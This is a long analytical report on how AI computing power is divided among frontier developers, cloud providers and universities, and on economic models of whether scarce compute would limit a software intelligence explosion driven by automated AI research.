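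Anthropic's figure depends on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI could easily have got this wrong or slanted it. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. Two large Amazon sites that mainly serve Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million is plausible.

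For Google DeepMind, the calculation relies on some guesswork:

- Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running.
- Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half.
- DeepMind's overall share is then (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

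Each of the two assumed percentages could be off by twenty points or more, so DeepMind may well have had more computing than OpenAI. The estimate for Meta is also uncertain, because Meta doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between AI research and advertising.

Renting as much computing power as SpaceXAI, which ranks fifth with 615,000 H100-equivalents, would cost about $16 billion a year at the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour for an H100. A long contract would lower the hourly price, but the amount of computing power a newcomer would need to catch up keeps rising. OpenAI's, for example, grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

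### Research, training and inference

Self-improving AI would depend most directly on the computing that developers set aside for research. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D computing in 2025, half of its total computing bill, which Epoch AI equates to about 900,000 H100s at the end of the year. R&D's share of the bill was more than half in 2024.

Final training runs take only a small part of R&D computing. If Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI, 9.6% of R&D spending, still applied at the end of 2025, final runs would have used the equivalent of about 86,000 H100s year-round, leaving about 800,000 for experiments and other research. A rival with only enough computing for OpenAI's final training runs would have about a tenth of what it needed to match OpenAI's R&D.

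The other developers disclose less. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training. SemiAnalysis has estimated that about 40% of Google's computing goes to training at DeepMind. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to its cloud business. Together, those shares would leave only about a tenth for advertising, search and all of DeepMind's consumer products.

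Epoch AI also takes Google's accounts as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100-equivalents for research alone. Google spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, compared with $19 billion of R&D spending at OpenAI, and TPUs cost Google much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips. There is no comparable estimate of how Meta and SpaceXAI split their computing power between research and other uses.

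A developer can shift computing between customers and research. If OpenAI had moved all its customer computing to research at the end of 2025, it would have roughly doubled its research capacity but lost the revenue that helps pay for the chips. It could not have moved the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, because OpenAI probably doesn't control those chips. That computing may have been as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet.

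### How other organisations get chips

Most organisations outside the top five rent AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and dozens of neoclouds rent them out. University researchers can sometimes get publicly funded computing.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, sells mainly to very large companies. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer provided 45% of its revenue and another provided 20%. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer provided more than 10%. Microsoft also rents some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers, so the same chips can be rented out twice.

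Large customers typically sign five-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis, and Meta's $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031. Such contracts help a cloud company finance its data centres, but they take the chips off the market for most of the chips' useful lives. A small customer who wants chips for three months has to find some that nobody has reserved, or wait for a new site to open.

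Sometimes a developer has more computing than it needs. SpaceX built up about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Memphis by the middle of 2026 and has rented much of it to competitors:

| Customer | What it rents | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion |
| Google | 110,000 GPUs (probably about 280,000 H100-equivalents) | $920 million |
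| Reflection AI | Not known | $150 million |

Google's payments come to about $4.50 per hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 in the long contracts it signed in 2025. Rents rose in between, so not all of the difference is a penalty for buying late. But even Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, was paying a high price for extra capacity in 2026.

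The third customer, Reflection AI, is a start-up that develops models, so its deal is better evidence of newcomers' access to computing. At Google's price, its $150 million a month would rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents. That is well under a tenth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, but far more than a company could have bought off the shelf. A start-up can evidently get a large cluster if investors give it $1.8 billion a year for one.

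### Commitments and capital spending

The largest developers are also reserving computing that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $895 billion. At the rate it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, that sum would last almost 23 years, so the company must expect to buy far more computing each year than it does now. The total isn't comparable with a single year's bill, and it doesn't measure how many chips Anthropic can use today.

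Cloud companies are building to meet this demand, and hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expected the AI industry's total capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. By June, the five hyperscalers were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations would bring in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to use savings or raise outside money, making it less certain that spending can keep growing at the same rate.

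In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing. If they quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and exceed 80% in five, leaving less than 20% for other buyers.

Everyone else can have more chips even as their share falls, at least at first. In the first year of this example, the world's computing grows from 1 unit to 3, and the two leaders' computing grows from 0.2 to 0.8. That leaves all other users with 2.2 units, 2.75 times the 0.8 they had before. They would still face a shortage if their demand grew faster than that, and demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year.

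The growth in this example also can't continue for long, because once the leaders use most of the world's chips, their computing can grow only as fast as the total. For their computing to keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

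### Renting a large cluster at short notice

A group that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 0.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Ownership counts are almost no help in judging whether it could rent that many within a month, because they include chips sitting in warehouses and chips reserved by customers until 2031 as well as chips that are free tomorrow.

For its figures on users, Epoch AI counts the chips a developer has at its disposal and doesn't model how busy they are. Its one rough check was on CoreWeave, whose 2025 revenue would have been about $4.9 billion if customers had paid for 80% of its chip-hours at typical prices. Actual revenue was $5.1 billion, so CoreWeave probably had few chips without a paying customer, though some customers may have left chips idle.

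Much of the other evidence on shortages and idle chips comes from companies with a commercial interest. Nvidia and the cloud providers benefit if customers believe chips are scarce, because worried customers sign longer contracts. Sellers of software for managing GPUs benefit if customers believe many chips are idle. CoreWeave has publicised a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

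SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry but has no obvious stake of this kind. Its finding that half of the providers it approached could not offer even 64 chips is therefore better evidence of a real shortage in early 2026. In November, Epoch AI still said that demand exceeded supply.

A large training run works best on chips in one place with fast connections between them, and few sites are big enough. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. Before such a site opens, its owner or main customers have usually planned to use all of it. Copies of a finished model and small experiments can run at many smaller sites, so a group with scattered chips could run a workforce of machine researchers more easily than it could train a frontier model.

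Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that a very large cluster can pass quickly from one company to another. But Anthropic could pay $15 billion a year, and a competitor was willing to give up an entire data centre. Another group with the same money might have found nothing available that month. Cloud companies rarely publish the information needed to judge such a group's chances, including when existing contracts expire, how much capacity is unreserved and whom the owners would refuse to serve.

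## Surveys and publication records on computing in universities

Many more groups could work on self-improving AI if university researchers had enough chips. In a 2022 survey, US researchers worried more about talent and data than about computing. Publication records from the same period, however, show university teams losing ground in the research that needed the most computing. These findings can both be true, but they are now dated. More recent studies find that a typical academic researcher can use about four chips at a time and often has to wait for them.

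### The 2022 survey

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, ran the survey. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Resource Democratization*, a paper for the AAAI conference on AI. They listed 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They then added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn. After three pilots in late spring 2022, they sent out the main survey in June and a small follow-up in July.

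The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If everyone on the list got an invitation, fewer than 2% replied. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

A separate CSET report describes a survey of more than four hundred AI researchers, almost certainly the same survey as in the AAAI paper. Everyone who wrote the AAAI paper worked at CSET, the sample sizes match and the findings agree point by point. The two publications should therefore count as a single piece of evidence.

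Gelles and colleagues asked in several ways how much talent, computing and data mattered:

| Question | Talent | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive AI progress over the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

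Fifty-nine percent of respondents strongly agreed that computing had driven progress in the previous decade, more than for any other factor. For the next decade, they put better algorithms first, at 53%.

Gelles and colleagues also asked how often shortages had changed respondents' plans in the past two years. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of computing. 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

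In a survey by Gelles and colleagues, academics reported spending much less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project of the past five years, but using about as many GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might be using cheaper and slower chips. An A100, a data centre chip, performs about 310 trillion operations a second, and an RTX 3090, a desktop chip, performs about 70 trillion, so the same number of GPU-hours can provide about four times as much computing on an A100.

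Some results did not fit the general pattern. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for computing had grown faster than their access to it. People who already used a lot of computing worried more about getting enough, and academics among the heaviest users worried most.

### The publication record

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of about 650 notable machine learning models rather than a survey of researchers. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, the share built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams entirely from industry built 81% of these models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry labs built 16 on their own and academic institutions built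 one.

They then used OpenAlex, a database of research papers, to compare the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, with about 1.2 million publications. In each subfield, they counted how often abstracts used words linked to heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of these words went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams. In natural language processing, the study of text and speech, the fall was 2.43%.

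Counting words is a rough way to measure computing. The list included "days", "costs" and "engineering", which can appear in any abstract, although Besiroglu and colleagues got similar results with other word lists. The academic share can also fall while academics publish more. If academics went from 90 papers a year to 180 while industry went from 10 to 60, the academic share would fall from 90% to 75%.

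Papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, give more direct evidence on hardware. Groups with industry members reported using hardware five times as powerful as other groups'. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. The sample size is unclear because the study's methods section describes 519 randomly chosen papers from 2021, while a chart caption gives 2,333.

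Besiroglu and colleagues also found researchers turning to models that companies had built. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied or built on BERT and its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, about 3% of the conference's papers. The count includes papers from industry, so on its own it is weak evidence of a change in academic research.

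Later data show the same shift on a much larger scale. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers from eight leading conferences for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses. Foundation-model papers made up 2% of accepted papers in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the foundation-model papers in the study, and industry researchers led 1,425.

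Academics were still publishing on the subject, but few were building the models. Only 13% of the papers were about pre-training, the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Most of the rest were about adapting or running existing models, most often Meta's open-weight Llama models.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different people. Besiroglu and colleagues measured who built the largest models, which few researchers had ever tried to do. Gelles and colleagues surveyed researchers in general, and described work on large foundation models as an exception that was held back by computing but involved only a small minority. The way they drew their sample suggests that most of their industry respondents worked outside the few labs that trained the largest models. The similarity between the sectors is therefore between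 ordinary academics and ordinary industry researchers.

Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit the computing they have. Someone with four chips may never consider a project that needs a thousand, and so would not report having rejected it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Gelles and colleagues suggest self-selection as a reason why heavy users worried most about computing. Self-selection would also produce the pattern in the publication record, because academics would move towards topics that need less computing without feeling short of chips from day to day.

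Canadian researchers who wanted a lot of computing in 2022 had trouble getting it. Canada's national research platform had 3,062 GPUs, and its annual competition awarded only 24% of the GPUs that applicants requested, compared with 94% of the storage, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2022). Applicants may ask for more than they need when they expect to receive less, but that would probably inflate storage requests too.

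Gelles and colleagues finished collecting survey responses a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when foundation models were still a small part of AI research. That timing can't explain why their findings differ from those of Besiroglu and colleagues, who also used data from 2022 and earlier. But it does make the survey a poor guide to the present. A third of conference papers are now about foundation models, so the heavy users of computing who were an exception in 2022 probably make up a much larger part of the field.

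### Chips per researcher

The best-known study of the computing hardware available to academics is *$100K or 100 Days*, by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024). In April 2024 they surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The best-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had any access to H100s, then the newest data centre chips.

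Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. The sample is very small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and word of mouth, which may have attracted those with complaints.

Eighty-five percent of respondents had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that buying is much cheaper for a university that will use the chips for years. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But a group that relies entirely on its university's own machines can't get more chips quickly, even if rental prices fall.

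Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what such a group could train. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days. They calculated from short timed runs that four A100s could reproduce it in 41 days with ordinary software settings and in 18 days with the best settings they found. The 18-day run would use 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original. The paper's title comes from the choice between training the model in 8 days on a $130,000 machine with four H100s and in 108 days on a $4,000 machine with two RTX 3090s.

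Training the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on four A100s or 32 days on eight H100s. Each attempt at a new training method would take as long again, so a university group could reproduce a small model but could not easily experiment on one of this size.

Publication data give almost the same number of chips per project. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on foundation models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few papers used far more. The median may be somewhat low, since only about a sixth of papers state how many GPUs they used. They also surveyed 229 first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the published number with the author's own account. Of those 140 authors, 46% said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said they had used fewer.

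*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to 2025. It covers 13,921 papers from three language-research conferences and records the largest set of GPUs that each paper reported. The median computing power rose from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the rated speed of four A100s or about 1.3 H100s. It grew by about 69% a year, far more slowly than OpenAI's computing.

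These papers come from companies as well as universities, and those with industry authors reported more computing. The median for academic papers alone is therefore probably lower.

Having more computing power made only a modest difference to a paper's influence. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all the computing power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After allowing for topic, year and similar factors, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. A small group can evidently do research that others find useful. But citations are a poor measure of progress towards more capable AI, and the data exclude frontier developers' unpublished work.

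### Waiting times and idle chips

Researchers who share a university cluster sometimes have to wait to use it. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports waiting times on a university cluster with 319 A100s. Over ten days in autumn 2024, 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. At busy times, even single-GPU jobs could wait for days. About 95% of jobs asked for only one GPU, perhaps partly because jobs that asked for more waited longer.

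AI researchers also had to share the cluster with other scientists. Chemistry and chemical engineering reserved 61% of the GPU time, while computer science and electrical engineering together reserved less than 10%, equivalent to about 30 chips.

While jobs queued, the cluster used on average only 29% of its GPUs' processing capacity and 16% of their memory. Each job reserves a whole GPU for as long as it runs, even if it needs little of the chip, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of the processing capacity. Only about a fifth of users' estimates of how long their jobs would take were within a factor of two, so the scheduling software had poor information. Sheinberg and colleagues argue that better scheduling and letting several jobs share a GPU could recover much of the lost capacity. If they are right, a university could do considerably more research without buying more chips.

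Queues would be a particular problem for AI agents, which can otherwise work day and night. Suppose an agent runs 40 one-hour experiments in sequence, each depending on the result of the one before. A developer with idle chips could finish them in 40 hours, but if the agent had to wait two hours for a chip before each experiment, they would take 120 hours.

### Differences between universities

Access to GPUs varies widely around the typical figure of four. A professor at a US liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A University of Utah presentation, by contrast, describes a supercomputer with 264 H200s. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that inequality between countries in AI publications has risen sharply over the past decade.

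The gap between universities may be growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year of an annual survey, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. These figures cover only departments that grant PhDs, so they leave out the smaller colleges that are likely to have the least.

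In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still quoted a four-GPU figure from 2024, apparently the one from Khandelwal and colleagues. Many groups may have newer chips now, but there seems to be little recent survey evidence on how many they have.

### The US National AI Research Resource

Governments try to narrow these gaps by sharing computing among universities. The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on publicly funded supercomputers with contributions from companies.

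Antypas (2024), in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, reported more than 150 requests in the pilot's first open call. The Department of Energy announced 35 first-round awards in *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. If these awards came from the same call, fewer than a quarter of the requests succeeded.

The programme has grown since then. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. When NSF announced a permanent operations centre in September 2026, it reported over 800 research projects. Allen and Taufer give a figure of about 900, which includes educators.

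NAIRR's capacity has not grown in the same way. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that NAIRR's systems had a combined speed of 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in April 2024, and equated this with about 5,000 H100s, apparently using a slower version of the chip. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the total is about 3,800 H100-equivalents. One ageing supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the combined speed and was due to close that October.

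A list of systems from January 2026 no longer includes Summit. The list appears in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a presentation by Dahan (2026), and allows a new estimate:

- Five clusters have 1,360 chips of the H100 generation between them.
- About 900 A100s, each a little under a third as fast, add about 280 H100-equivalents.
- About 1,200 older or smaller GPUs add roughly 150.

The total is about 1,800 H100-equivalents, less than half the 2024 figure, although capacity outside Summit had nearly quadrupled. It leaves out some specialised AI processors and the companies' contributions, but it counts whole clusters, which also serve researchers outside NAIRR.

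At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using nearly a thousand times NAIRR's computing capacity. NAIRR also divides its capacity among many teams. Teams must use their allocations within 12 months, so if about 300 of the 600 were active at any one time, each would have six H100-equivalents on average. That is more than most academics had in 2024, but a very small fraction of what a frontier developer can put into a single project.

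According to NSF, the cloud provider Voltage Park has also promised one million H100-hours. That equals about 114 H100s running for a year. NAIRR also offers model services from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some researchers can use frontier models without hosting them. But company support is less dependable than a public cluster. In January 2026, the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were all paused.

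In 2024, CSET also estimated the total computing NAIRR could provide, by multiplying the speed of each system by the time set aside on it for AI projects. The result was about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A single project that received all of it and used the hardware perfectly could have trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but not its successor, GPT-4.

New public funding is small next to private spending. NSF will pay $35 million over five years for the operations centre, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). The centre will coordinate the systems and help people use them, so this money won't buy many chips. In August 2026, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. At $2.95 an hour, that would rent about 3,900 H100s for a year, if none of it went on data or training staff.

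Better-equipped universities may get much of the benefit of public computing programmes. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of the national computing systems and took about three-quarters of the computing time. Gelles and colleagues had warned in their survey paper that a public programme could widen the gap between heavy and light users if those who already use the most computing are also the keenest to apply for more.

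### Canada and Europe

Demand in Canada has stayed close to its 2022 level. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications for large allocations in 2025, compared with 716 in 2022.

Several European countries have larger public machines than NAIRR's. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 chips of the same generation. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 such chips and supports one of the European Union's AI factories, which offer computing and technical help to researchers and companies.

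The EU's planned gigafactories would be even larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were like those Google rents from SpaceX, one site would have the computing power of roughly 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. University researchers would have to share such a site with companies.

### Getting access in time

Public programmes also take time to grant access. NAIRR reviews proposals about once a month and tells successful applicants within three months. Setting up their access takes another one to three weeks. NAIRR reviews requests for smaller start-up allocations, which cover projects of up to three months on one system, in about two weeks.

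These delays are manageable for ordinary research. But if a software intelligence explosion lasted only a few months, a university team that applied for a full allocation at the start could spend much of that time waiting for an answer. A frontier developer could reassign its own chips immediately.

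## Economic models of machine labour and scarce computing

A university or start-up with few chips could still do a lot of research if cheap machine researchers made up for the experiments it can't run. Economists study such questions by asking how easily one input to production can replace another. They use the same approach to predict what happens to people's pay once computing can do their work.

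### The price of a skill that computing can reproduce

When a model can do the same work as a person, the cost of the computing it needs caps what an employer who cares only about cost will pay the person. Suppose a model needs two hours on an H100 to do what an engineer does in one hour. At the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour, the computing costs $5.90, so the employer will pay the engineer at most $5.90 for that hour. If the model needs 100 H100-hours instead, the cap rises to $295.

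Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this argument. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, and wrote the chapter for a volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work at a finite cost in computing, and that the stock of computing keeps growing. People and machines then add to the same total:

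work done = human hours + (computing used ÷ computing needed to replace one human hour)

An hour of human work is therefore worth the computing it saves. In the long run, for work that machines also do:

wage = output from one more unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the worker

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so computers eventually do all of it. Some supplementary work may be left to people, but they earn less than it would cost to replace them, because employers would otherwise automate the work.

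In this model, the price of computing is what it could earn in its best alternative use, which may be far above the cost of making it, so wages don't fall to zero. A chip shortage raises the pay at which a person can compete with a machine, so the 2026 rise in chip rental prices slightly favoured human workers.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up an economy without it and produce what they used to. This result does not hold if AI competes with them for another scarce resource, such as land. Labour's share of total income still falls towards zero, because computing grows and the number of people does not.

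That outcome is a long way off. The 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, they match about 20 million people, or 0.25% of the world's population.

The economist Robin Hanson had been making a harsher version of the wage argument since the 1990s. He wrote about emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. An owner can copy an emulation almost for free, so competition between copies pushes their wage down to roughly the cost of the hardware and energy they run on. People who can do only the same work earn no more than that.

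Hanson and Restrepo disagree mainly about the supply of hardware. In Hanson's account, factories keep adding hardware until a copy earns just enough to cover its cost. Restrepo takes the amount of computing at each date as given, so the owners of hardware can earn much more than it cost to make. The present market looks more like Restrepo's model, since Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs.

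How the economy reaches the long run depends on what is limiting automation. If computing is scarce, employers automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If the necessary algorithm hasn't been found, workers with a scarce skill can earn a large premium until someone finds it, and their wage then drops to the cost of the computing that does the same work. This may be the situation of AI researchers, whose employers pay them hundreds of dollars an hour.

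In Restrepo's model, computing can also do scientific research. Technology then advances in proportion to the growth of computing, and there is no explosion. This result follows largely from assuming that the computing needed for each task eventually stops falling and that the growth of computing doesn't depend on AI. It doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion, which would be a burst of rapid progress before software reaches its limit.

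### Unlimited researchers with a fixed number of chips

To study such a burst, economists usually start from a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, both human and machine, and K is the compute available for experiments. The weight α sets how much labour contributes relative to compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). With an elasticity of 0.7, if labour became 10% cheaper relative to compute, a developer would use about 7% more labour per unit of compute.

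When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps progress.

To find the ceiling, set α to 0.5 and both L and K to 1, so that today's pace is also 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves (0.5)^(1/ρ):

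- With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 times today's pace.
- With ρ = −0.4, it is 0.5⁻²·⁵ = 5.7 times today's pace.

The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today's, as labour grows and compute stays the same.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
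| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ little at first. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is zero, a gap that would be hard to detect inside a real company. So developers could automate a good deal of research before anyone learned which value of ρ was correct.

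The ceilings also depend on the weight α. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, they fall from 32 to 7.6 and from 5.7 to 2.8.

### Researchers and experiments share the same chips

Machine researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them takes compute away from experiments. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each chip can run one machine researcher, and a researcher and a chip's worth of experiments contribute equally. The best split is then 50,000 chips for each, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them.

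Now suppose better software lets each chip run 1,000 researchers. If ρ is −0.4, the developer should give only about 12% of its chips to researchers and move the rest to experiments, because experiments have become the scarce input. Its research output rises about sevenfold. If ρ is zero, it should keep the even split, and output rises 32-fold. If ρ is 0.5 (an elasticity of 2), it should use nearly all its chips to run researchers.

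How a developer divides its chips between running agents and running experiments is therefore some evidence about the elasticity. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to internal coding inference is weak evidence, because a developer would make that change when its agents first became useful, whatever the elasticity. The share would be more informative once machines did most of the research. If labour and experiments are complements, it should then fall as agents get cheaper.

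A large developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way. They assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. The leading developers employ only thousands of researchers, so even the low estimate of 2 million would take them to the right-hand side of the table, where the value of ρ makes a large difference.

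### The argument for a hard limit

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that ideas and experiments are probably complements, so a software explosion would last only until it ran short of compute. They knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that the explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought, which quotes and answers this argument, reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings of about 2 to 100.

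The case also rests on machine learning research, where researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance may take more experiments than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that better software may do little to reduce the compute that experiments need. If so, models that leave out experiments would overstate the likelihood of an intelligence explosion.

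New algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in pre-training has multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year for frontier models but by only 1.5 for small ones. In their extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until training compute also grows.

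But they also suggest a less worrying explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work at a fixed size.

### The argument that the limit is weaker

In Forethought's reply, Tom Davidson argues that estimates from other industries are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. Elasticity estimates also tend to be closer to 1 over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Reorganising takes people years, but fast machine researchers might do it in days or weeks.

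The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI systems would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, a ceiling of 5.7 is too low, because better human researchers alone would exceed it. However, these are guesses from a very small group.

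Forethought also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the number of experiments a chip can run grows as fast as the number of AI researchers it can run, both inputs double together. In this production function, doubling both inputs doubles output at any value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears.

This works only if the experiments can stay the same size. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the largest in use, and developers use every efficiency gain to build larger models, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. Forethought replies that developers' largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of experiments near that scale that the world could run therefore fell, but algorithms kept improving.

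Researchers may also be able to get around the limit by drawing conclusions from smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, or building better tools around existing models. Any one of these could be enough for progress to continue.

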